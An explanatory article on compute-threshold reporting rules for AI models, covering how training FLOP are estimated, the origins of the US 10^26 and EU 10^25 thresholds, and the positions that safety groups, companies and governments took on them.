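# Advocacy for compute-threshold reporting rules in the United States, the European Union and US states

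## What a training-compute threshold measures and what it triggers

A training-compute threshold is a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which the developer has extra obligations. The developer must usually report to a government body, and sometimes must also run tests or take security measures. Since 2023, AI safety groups (non-profit organisations that campaign or do research mainly on severe risks from advanced AI) have asked governments in the United States and the European Union for reporting rules based on such thresholds. Companies and trade associations have disputed nearly every part of these rules. The two most debated thresholds are 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), set by the EU's AI Act of 2024, and 10^26, ten times higher, set by President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. American bills have mostly kept the higher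 figure.

### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer's machines carry out to train a model. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. During training, the machines repeatedly pass data through the model and use arithmetic to adjust its parameters, the numerical values that hold what it has learned.

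This total is different from a chip's speed, which manufacturers rate in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's rating to the car's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, completes 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that pace, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU threshold.

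Training compute excludes inference compute, the operations a model uses when it answers, although for a popular model these can add up to more than the training took. Pistillo and colleagues found no accepted standard for which parts of training to count. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of general data. The AI Act's count is cumulative and also includes fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds of training) and the generation of synthetic data, which has caused its own disputes. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that outside firms often fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep remeasuring its compute.

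### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers estimate the number of computing operations used to train a model, either from the model's design or from the machines that train it. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines for model providers and lets providers choose.

Estimating training compute from a model's design requires the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

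training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The machines first run the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

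Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good example because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so the model falls under the EU rules but not the American ones. The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the extra arithmetic that long texts require. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the result with a more detailed calculation that gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

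Using the wrong parameter count can cause a much larger error. Many models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network, and only the parameters that are active for a token should count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large as a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 with the active parameters. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times as much, and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

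The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. They spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Suppose a developer has a cluster with a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a size that xAI's site in Memphis was the first to reach, in July 2024. At 40% utilisation the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and so

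10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

At 20% utilisation, the same run would take 58 days, and at 60% it would take about 19. At 40%, the cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations before the end of the third day.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design, which companies guard closely. But hardware records cannot separate different tasks run on the same chips, so if the law excludes certain steps from the count, a developer may have to use the formula with parameters and tokens instead. Developers can also use either method in advance, with planned figures, which matters for any rule that requires notice before training ends.

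Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods' results differed by at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size don't change the answer for Llama 3.1 405B, but they can for a model near the threshold. A provider who reports a figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could, within the 30% margin, be on either side. The total also depends on what counts as one operation. Under a note in the US Commerce Department's 2024 draft reporting rule, a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations. A developer who counted the pair as one would halve its total.

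### What crossing the line sets off

The same threshold can trigger very different legal consequences. The lightest is a duty to notify the government, and the clearest example is the Commerce Department's draft rule, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the Federal Register (2024). Developers would have had to email BIS each quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. So would anyone acquiring a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, which is the cluster in the example above. BIS would then have sent them questions, to be answered within 30 days, about the security of the training process, who holds the model's weights (the parameters that in effect make up the model), and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour.

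The draft did not require developers to run such tests or to hold a model back. Heim and Koessler think such a reporting duty has more force than it appears to, because a company that must report its test results will not want to tell the government it has none. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the draft in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act has rules for all "general-purpose AI models", those that can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the stricter class. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112 of the Act, the deadline is this early because developers allocate computing capacity up front and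 so can know well before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

A provider can rebut the presumption but bears the burden of doing so. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may argue, along with its notice, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that alters details of an EU law without a new legislative vote. The consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25. A separate, lower figure, 10^23, is part of the Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose at all.

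Lawmakers can also tie safety duties directly to a compute threshold. California's legislature passed a bill that did so, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to take a set of safety measures for any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, regardless of what the model could do.

The European threshold is lower than the American one, and crossing it has greater consequences. A provider that does not rebut the EU presumption must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

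That is roughly the reverse of what one would expect if, as Heim and Koessler propose, stricter requirements went with higher thresholds, other things equal. They also hold that a crude measure should trigger only obligations that are provisional and cheap to comply with. They think compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that the safeguards should depend on what the examination finds. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users counts as "very large" and must assess its risks. They nonetheless judge the AI Act to be mostly consistent with this approach, because a provider can contest the classification and codes of practice can fit the safeguards to test results. Pistillo and colleagues also describe compute as a filter, but the agreement should not count for too much, since Lennart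 Heim is an author of both papers and of the Joint Research Centre study.

### Two separate disputes

People who object to a threshold may be objecting to the measure or to the level, and the two are worth keeping apart.

The dispute is over whether training compute is a good enough indicator of danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships is loose, and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it as a first filter because the alternatives are harder to use. A developer can calculate compute before the model exists, but can test capabilities only once there is a model and count users only after its release.

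The choice of a compute threshold depends on which models a rule is meant to cover. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models of the time between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covered the leading models already on the market, while one of 10^26 applied only to models that nobody had yet reported building. A threshold below 10^25 would have added a margin of safety, but it would also have required paperwork for many models that would probably turn out to be harmless.

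Any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated as training compute grows. Pistillo and colleagues cite a four- to fivefold annual increase in the compute used to train notable models between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, training compute grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about a year and a half. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they put that capability within reach of start-ups and universities too, so a regulator who wants to spare them has a reason to raise it.

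The same organisation can take different sides in the two disputes. An industry position paper on the EU guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supported compute as an imperfect proxy "for now", chiefly because training data volume would be a worse one, but also asked for an alternative route based on capabilities. A company that calls compute a poor measure may want a different test or only a higher threshold.

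### Where groups press their case

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it opens a comment docket, a public file for written responses. BIS gave the public 30 days, until 11 October 2024, to comment on its draft through regulations.gov. It asked in particular how often developers should report, how the bureau should collect and store the sensitive information, and whether the thresholds were right. Companies could mark parts of their comments confidential if they also filed a public version. Support for compute thresholds also appears in dockets on other subjects. Pistillo and colleagues point to two letters, from 2023 and 2024, that supported using them in proposed rules on American investment in foreign technology.

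The EU has no single equivalent while a law is being made. The Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiate over it. Groups send position papers to the negotiators and to national capitals. Some of these papers appear on the groups' own websites or in lobby registers; the industry paper just mentioned is in the register of the German parliament. After a law has passed, the Commission consults on how to apply it. Its AI Office circulated a working paper (European Commission, 2025) before the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) came out in July 2025. With the paper came an online survey that covered, among other things, how to estimate training compute. The study by Erben and colleagues came from a pool of 15 outside specialists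 recruited by the Joint Research Centre, who also gave their views on the guidelines.

Advocates can shape the text of a bill more directly in state legislatures. In California, an organisation that sponsors a bill brings the idea to a legislator, often helps draft the bill, and gathers support while the legislator carries it. Supporters and opponents write to the committees that hear the bill, and committee staff list them in published analyses. If the bill passes, both sides write to the governor, who can sign or veto it.

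## How compute became the proposed trigger and 10^26 entered US policy in 2023

The figure of 10^26 operations appeared in a research paper in July 2023, in Senate testimony in September and in a presidential order at the end of October. Its proponents wanted rules that would apply to a dangerous model before anyone had built it, so they needed a property that a developer could know in advance.

### The early form of the argument

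*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that might threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and non-profit researchers, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They wanted developers to register and report on such models so that regulators could anticipate new developments, and they wanted enforceable safety standards, with government licences as a possible further step for the riskiest work.

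It was hard to define which models the rules would cover. A definition based on dangerous capabilities fits the purpose best, but someone would have to judge how dangerous a model was before knowing whether the law applied to it, and nobody could do that reliably. A threshold based on a count of operations avoids this problem. Anderljung and colleagues called a compute threshold simple and objective, and noted that developers could work out from their plans whether they would cross it. Developers with enough money for that much computing could probably also afford to comply.

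The number 10^26 appears only as an example, in an appendix, where the authors suggest two different uses for it. One is to treat any general model above it as potentially dangerous. The other is to exempt every model below it, to spare small companies and academics. The first use is a trigger, which applies the rules to all models above the threshold, whereas an exemption leaves the regulator to decide which of those models need rules. The authors estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run would cost close to $100 million or more, and they make no firm recommendation.

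They also saw two ways a fixed threshold could fail. Better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and a developer could openly release a model just below the threshold for someone else to train further. For the first problem, they suggested a formula that lowers the threshold as newer models improve on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. For the second, they suggested some minimal conditions on the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26, those conditions could have applied to models as low as 10^24, well below the most advanced models of the time.

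Some of the authors preferred a relative definition, such as any model that uses more compute than the systems already on the market. That threshold would have adjusted to industry changes without being updated, but a developer's obligations would have depended on what its competitors had released. Sara Hooker of the research lab Cohere For AI, one of the listed authors, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete.

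### The fuller case

Heim and Koessler wrote partly in answer to Hooker. They link compute to capability and risk using "scaling laws", the regular relationships that researchers have measured between a model's training compute and its prediction errors. In their account, a more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures, such as biased answers, will affect more people.

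Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer can lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less capable, but with a given design and training method, cutting the compute makes the model less capable and so less dangerous. Over time, better algorithms do allow developers to reach the same capability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress rather than evasion. This distinction matters for judging a company's conduct but is of little help to a regulator, because a capable model below the threshold goes unreported in either case.

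A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer has used and can confirm it without seeing the model's design or training data, whereas a test of capabilities may require access to details that the developer wants to keep secret. However, a company that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider to confirm its figures.

The argument about small developers depends on cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips in the previous section's example would cost about $125 million. A university laboratory would not cross such a threshold by accident. But Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar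 buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, so a threshold that costs $70 million to reach in 2024 would cost about half as much in 2026. Unless regulators raise the threshold, it will gradually cover smaller developers.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model after pre-training as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, which complicates their case. By that measure, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. They still want to count only pre-training, and suggest that regulators allow for later improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would. This keeps the count simple, but regulators then have to guess how much the techniques will improve.

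Other metrics, such as direct tests of capabilities and "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms, would track risk more closely but are harder to measure. Heim and Koessler therefore use compute only as a first filter and let the safeguards depend on later tests. A developer might have to secure a large model as a precaution, but could relax the safeguards if tests showed they were unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full risk assessment.

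Heim and Koessler would also keep compute out of most AI law. They would address discrimination in hiring through rules on uses, since it depends on how an employer uses a system. Because a model of any size can infringe copyright, they would handle infringement through rules for all general-purpose models.

### Requests to the federal government

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Its questions covered audits, certification and licensing. NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people in an institutional role.

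The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford-based non-profit whose researchers later advocated using compute, concentrated on audits and assessments in its *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy*. The developer Anthropic (2023) asked more directly for reports on training, urging the government to "require pre-registration for large AI training runs". *Charting a path to AI accountability*, Anthropic's summary of its comment, says the purpose was to make regulators aware of potential risks. Anthropic wanted a separate threshold, based on safety tests, to determine when a company should halt a release. Heim and Koessler later defended much the same division, using compute to determine who reports and tests to determine what follows.

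OpenAI also went further than a reporting rule. According to Search Engine Journal, it suggested in its comment that future foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) might need registration and licensing if they carried significant risks. It had earlier called for governments to have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", a statement collected in *AI labs statements on governance*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, asked for a lighter approach, with risk-based rules that would fill gaps in existing law.

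The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ran its own consultation on national AI priorities that summer. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), all at GovAI, asked the office to make frontier developers "report training runs above a certain threshold", but did not specify the threshold. They suggested starting with a voluntary pilot in which companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would share information about their compute use and test results. They also wanted cloud providers to identify customers who bought very large amounts of computing, as banks must identify theirs. They thought licences might become necessary but were unsure whether the next generation of models would justify them.

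Three of the four, Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, also signed GovAI's comment to NTIA. Anderljung was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Heim later wrote the fuller defence with Koessler. Much of the early case for compute came from a few people at one institute, so agreement among these documents is weaker evidence of broad support than it would be if unconnected people had written them.

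Other safety groups took a stronger request directly to Congress. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (2023), a youth advocacy group and a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, declared "firm support of a tiered federal licensing regime" similar to one proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Licensing would have required developers to get the government's permission, whereas the reporting rule the White House adopted only required them to tell the government what they were doing.

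### Section 4.2 of the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broad models that could pose serious security risks (Federal Register, 2023).

Companies had to report on the security of their training, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, all of which the department's later draft rule covered too. They also had to describe how they guarded the weights and what they had done to make the model safer.

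Until the government's standards agency wrote guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had run on certain dangers. These included whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain or use, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

The order told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters the rules covered, and to update the definition regularly. Until the department did so, the order set a general threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid it by training with a different number format. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

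The argument that a threshold spares small developers does not hold for the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. At Heim and Koessler's rates, a training run of that size costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. They were unsure whether compute thresholds suit biology at all, because scaling laws are less well established there and data quality matters more for specialised tools. They cite an estimate that one biological model had passed 10^23 by July 2024. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by then.

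Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. By default, this applied to machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A separate provision required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Its default test was stricter, since a model's training had to use more than 10^26 operations and also take place on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold.

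The order required reports from developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. The White House therefore did not need a new law from Congress, but the reporting duty was also easier to undo without one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the permanent reporting rule proposed under it had taken effect.

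### Where 10^26 came from

Congress had heard parts of this design months earlier. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, testified to a Senate subcommittee on how the Defense Department should handle AI. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. His example for a training run was 10^27 "bit operations", which is a different unit from the one in the order. If an operation on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, counts as 16 bit operations, his figure comes to about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, a little below the order's 10^26.

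Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND who had worked in the Biden White House, proposed the same number in the Senate. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) suggested a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". Developers above it would have had to keep their models secure and undergo independent assessments, and the government could have held back models that failed. The order imposed lighter duties. Alstott also wanted reports on clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, while Matheny's example had been 1,000. The order's cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, so the White House did not simply copy RAND's figures.

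RAND took part in drafting the order, though accounts differ on how much. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a Politico report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described a smaller role, providing initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, but this is an overstatement, because section 4.2 calls for reports on security and testing where Alstott wanted binding requirements. Cruz was openly hostile to the order, which he presented as a step towards censorship.

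The public record does not show who chose 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had co-authors at three large AI companies, had already used the figure as an example. Alstott may have taken it from there, or both may have used a figure already familiar among researchers. RAND helped draft section 4, so it could plausibly have influenced the number, but neither the testimony nor Cruz's letter establishes that it did. The origin of the biological threshold is even less clear. Alstott spoke at length about biological weapons but gave no compute figure for biological models, and his proposals on biology concerned companies that make genetic material to order.

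The reason for setting the threshold so high is better documented. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no broadly capable model yet had capabilities dangerous enough to need such rules, but that the next generation might. That view implies a threshold several times above the training compute of the largest existing model. Heim and Koessler also describe the order's thresholds as designed to capture future models. The people behind such rules called the figure an imperfect way to separate current systems from the next generation, according to a 2024 KSL news report, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. The report gave 10^26 as a number of calculations per second, which would be a million times the speed of the clusters the order covered.

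Because the threshold was high, the order also imposed no requirements on companies for the general models they had already released. It did cover planned training runs, so a developer preparing a run above the threshold would have had to report before any model crossed it.

Early reactions from the industry focused on the burden on developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that an American developer who crossed 10^26 would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies", and that a European one could expect the same at 10^25. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the number itself. In a podcast in the summer of 2024, which KSL quoted, he asked what would happen if a model of that size were needed to cure cancer. The order would have let a company build such a model as long as it reported the work. His objection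 is stronger against a licensing regime, or against a bill such as California's SB 1047, which attached safety duties to the same number.

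## The EU negotiations of 2023 and the 10^25 line

The US president could set a threshold by executive order, but in the EU, the Commission, the Parliament and the Council had to agree on every clause of the AI Act. For much of 2023 they were divided over whether the Act should regulate general models at all. A draft of 28 November 2023 still used the American figure of 10^26, but by 6 December, when the last round of talks opened, it was 10^25.

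### How general models got into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI. It banned a few and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment. It did not cover models with no set purpose. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, date the first calls for rules on such models to August 2021. One came that month from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that later asked Congress for licensing, in its response to the Commission's consultation. The institute was arguing about which systems the Act should cover, and a compute threshold entered the talks only two years later. The institute also published the Act's successive drafts on a public website, which other groups used as a reference.

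The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but a provider could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its terms, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written soon after the final deal. The Parliament's position of June 2023 went much further. Article 28b of its text placed duties on the providers of all foundation models, regardless of the models' size. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test the model throughout its development, and register it in an EU database.

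The two positions then went into "trilogues", closed meetings in which the three institutions settle a common text. In its September recommendations, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), Microsoft preferred the Parliament's focus on models to the Council's approach. It objected to the compulsory use of independent experts, although it had promised to arrange outside audits of its most capable new models. It argued that a blanket requirement for all foundation models would be disproportionate and that there were too few qualified auditors. A rule confined to the most capable models would have met much of this objection.

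The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed such a rule the same month. Its paper *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) set out three tiers, with more duties at each level up. The lowest tier covered generative AI systems, which had more than 400 providers. The middle tier covered ordinary general-purpose models, with about 14 providers, and the top tier covered the most advanced models, with about 10. Six companies were in both upper tiers.

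The Future Society wanted to sort models by the generality of their capabilities, which it thought predicted risk quite well. It proposed using training compute as a proxy for generality until a better measure was available, because providers already track compute as a major cost and can forecast it. Because this argument links risk to generality, it fits a large chatbot better than a narrow but dangerous model, such as one for biology.

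### The October plan

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. On 17 October it sent their ambassadors the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which set out tiers of rules for foundation models. Providers of all foundation models would have some transparency duties. Providers of "very capable" models, meaning those whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not be fully understood, would have more. Before release, outside testers approved by a new AI Office would red-team these models, and the provider would have to assess and reduce the risks. After release, independent auditors would check compliance. As a last resort, the office could suspend a model.

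A separate category covered very widely used general-purpose systems. Its provisional thresholds were 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, and the second figure matched the threshold in the Digital Services Act.

The presidency justified using compute on the grounds that no tools yet existed to predict or measure the capabilities in question, so researchers had turned to proxies. It named no figure, but suggested setting the threshold at the amount of compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that the rules would fit the most advanced models when the Act took effect. It also acknowledged that the research behind the proxy was recent and concerned only language models.

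The negotiators had not yet chosen a number for the threshold, but the plan already contained most of the procedure that later became law: the presumption, the notice, the provider's right to contest the presumption, and the power to classify a model that fell below the threshold. The last two provisions made it possible to correct the threshold's errors.

### Google's case for performance tests

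Google responded that month with a paper for the negotiators, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google called thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers "unsuitable to determine risk" because they do not account for what a model produces. It preferred performance tests and compared them to crash tests for cars, from which a regulator learns more than from details of the production line.

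Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only if the design, training algorithm and data stayed the same. In practice, developers change all of them. Google pointed to LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that had performed surprisingly well, and to models that learn from the outputs of larger ones (distillation). Its LoRA example was less convincing, because LoRA mainly reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune an existing model and does little to reduce those needed for pre-training.

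Google then asked readers to imagine two models trained with the same amount of compute. One developer checks its data for bias and errors and tests the model continuously, and the other does neither. The first model is safer, but that is a weak argument against a threshold meant to decide which developers must do such checks. Under the Spanish plan, both developers would have had to assess their models, and the careful one would already have done most of the work.

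Its better argument was that models below the threshold can also be dangerous, and that a distilled model can have abilities its own training compute does not indicate. The AI Office's power to classify such models only partly addressed this, because someone would first have to notice the danger. Regularly updating the threshold would not solve the problem either, since dangerous models could still fall below a lower one.

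Google's alternative relied on tests that did not exist in usable form. Google wrote that performance evaluations and benchmarks "are not commonly established or defined", and that the field was "very nascent". It added that any tests written into the law would already be out of date, and that capability is not the same as risk, so the tests would also be a proxy for risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reached a similar view of the available benchmarks. It described HELM, a project that scores language models on seven measures such as accuracy, bias and toxicity, and noted that even this project had faced high costs and limited access to data.

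Google and the Spanish presidency agreed that nobody could yet measure capability reliably. The presidency wanted to use compute in the meantime, while Google wanted the Act to state a general aim and leave the definitions, tests and safeguards to voluntary codes. Under Google's approach, developers would have had no binding extra duties while industry and the Commission worked out those details, and the resulting code would still have been voluntary. The crash-test comparison fits this position poorly, because carmakers in the EU must pass standard crash tests before they can sell a new model. Google also opposed compulsory outside testing before release, which would have been one way to build the missing expertise.

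European start-ups objected on other grounds. In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the forum and three companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, accepted tiers in principle but rejected using compute to define them. They warned that the number would need constant updating and would be easy to get around. They also claimed that compute has no correlation with capabilities, except that a model may be "large". This claim goes well beyond Google's position and is hard to reconcile with the scaling research. They also treated FLOP as a speed and related the count to ordinary processors rather than GPUs, the chips developers use to train large models.

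The forum proposed dividing models by openness instead. A provider that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further duties. A closed model of any size would have needed outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterward. By endorsing this proposal in October, Aleph Alpha supported binding rules that would have been stricter for many closed models than the presidency's plan.

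### The block by France, Germany and Italy

In early November the talks still seemed to be moving towards tiered rules. Kohn and van Neerven describe a presidency draft of 5 November that would have required providers of the most powerful models to register them, assess systemic risks and accept audits. The main dispute was over who would define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. The Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

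In the second week of November, France and Germany, with Italy's support, came out against any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives left a meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing. By the following week he thought the odds were even, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

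In a joint paper on 18 November, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms" (Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). Developers would publish technical sheets that included their models' intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would draw up guidelines. Sanctions would not apply at first, and later would apply only to repeated breaches of the code, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

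The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, and that the Act should regulate applications rather than the technology. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, replied in a commentary on the final deal, *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), that without rules for foundation models the burden shifts to the many companies that build on them. Each would have to correct the same fault, which the model's developer could correct once and more cheaply. His argument is strong for faults in the model itself, such as explaining how to make a weapon, but weaker for harms that depend on the setting, such as an employer's misuse of a hiring tool.

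Kohn and van Neerven attribute the governments' reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared a serious disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. France and Germany themselves argued that companies such as Mistral would suffer under the Act.

That complaint was stronger against the Parliament's original Article 28b, which had no size limit, than against the tiers that had replaced it. That December, The Future Society counted six companies with models above 10^24 operations: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. A stricter tier starting at 10^24 or higher would not yet have covered Mistral or Aleph Alpha and would have applied mostly to their competitors. The duties for all models did affect both companies, though, and both could expect to train larger models later. Aleph Alpha had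 just received a funding commitment of $500 million.

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers would document their models in "model cards". Providers whose models posed a systemic risk, measured at first by compute, would face additional monitoring. The Commission would draw up non-binding codes of practice, and the text did not mention sanctions. Negotiators met on 21 November without reaching agreement, but they used this text from then on.

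### What compliance would cost

As the final talks approached, The Future Society tried to answer the complaint about burdens. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that following Article 28b, the strictest version then under discussion, would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model.

| Training compute | Private-sector models from this level up to the next | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
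|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 8 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | 2 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | 0 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The compliance cost has three parts. The Future Society assumed that the developer of a model trained with 10^24 operations would need three additional legal and operations staff and two additional red-teaming specialists for three months of internal evaluation. At San Francisco salaries, they would cost €362,500. The work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute.

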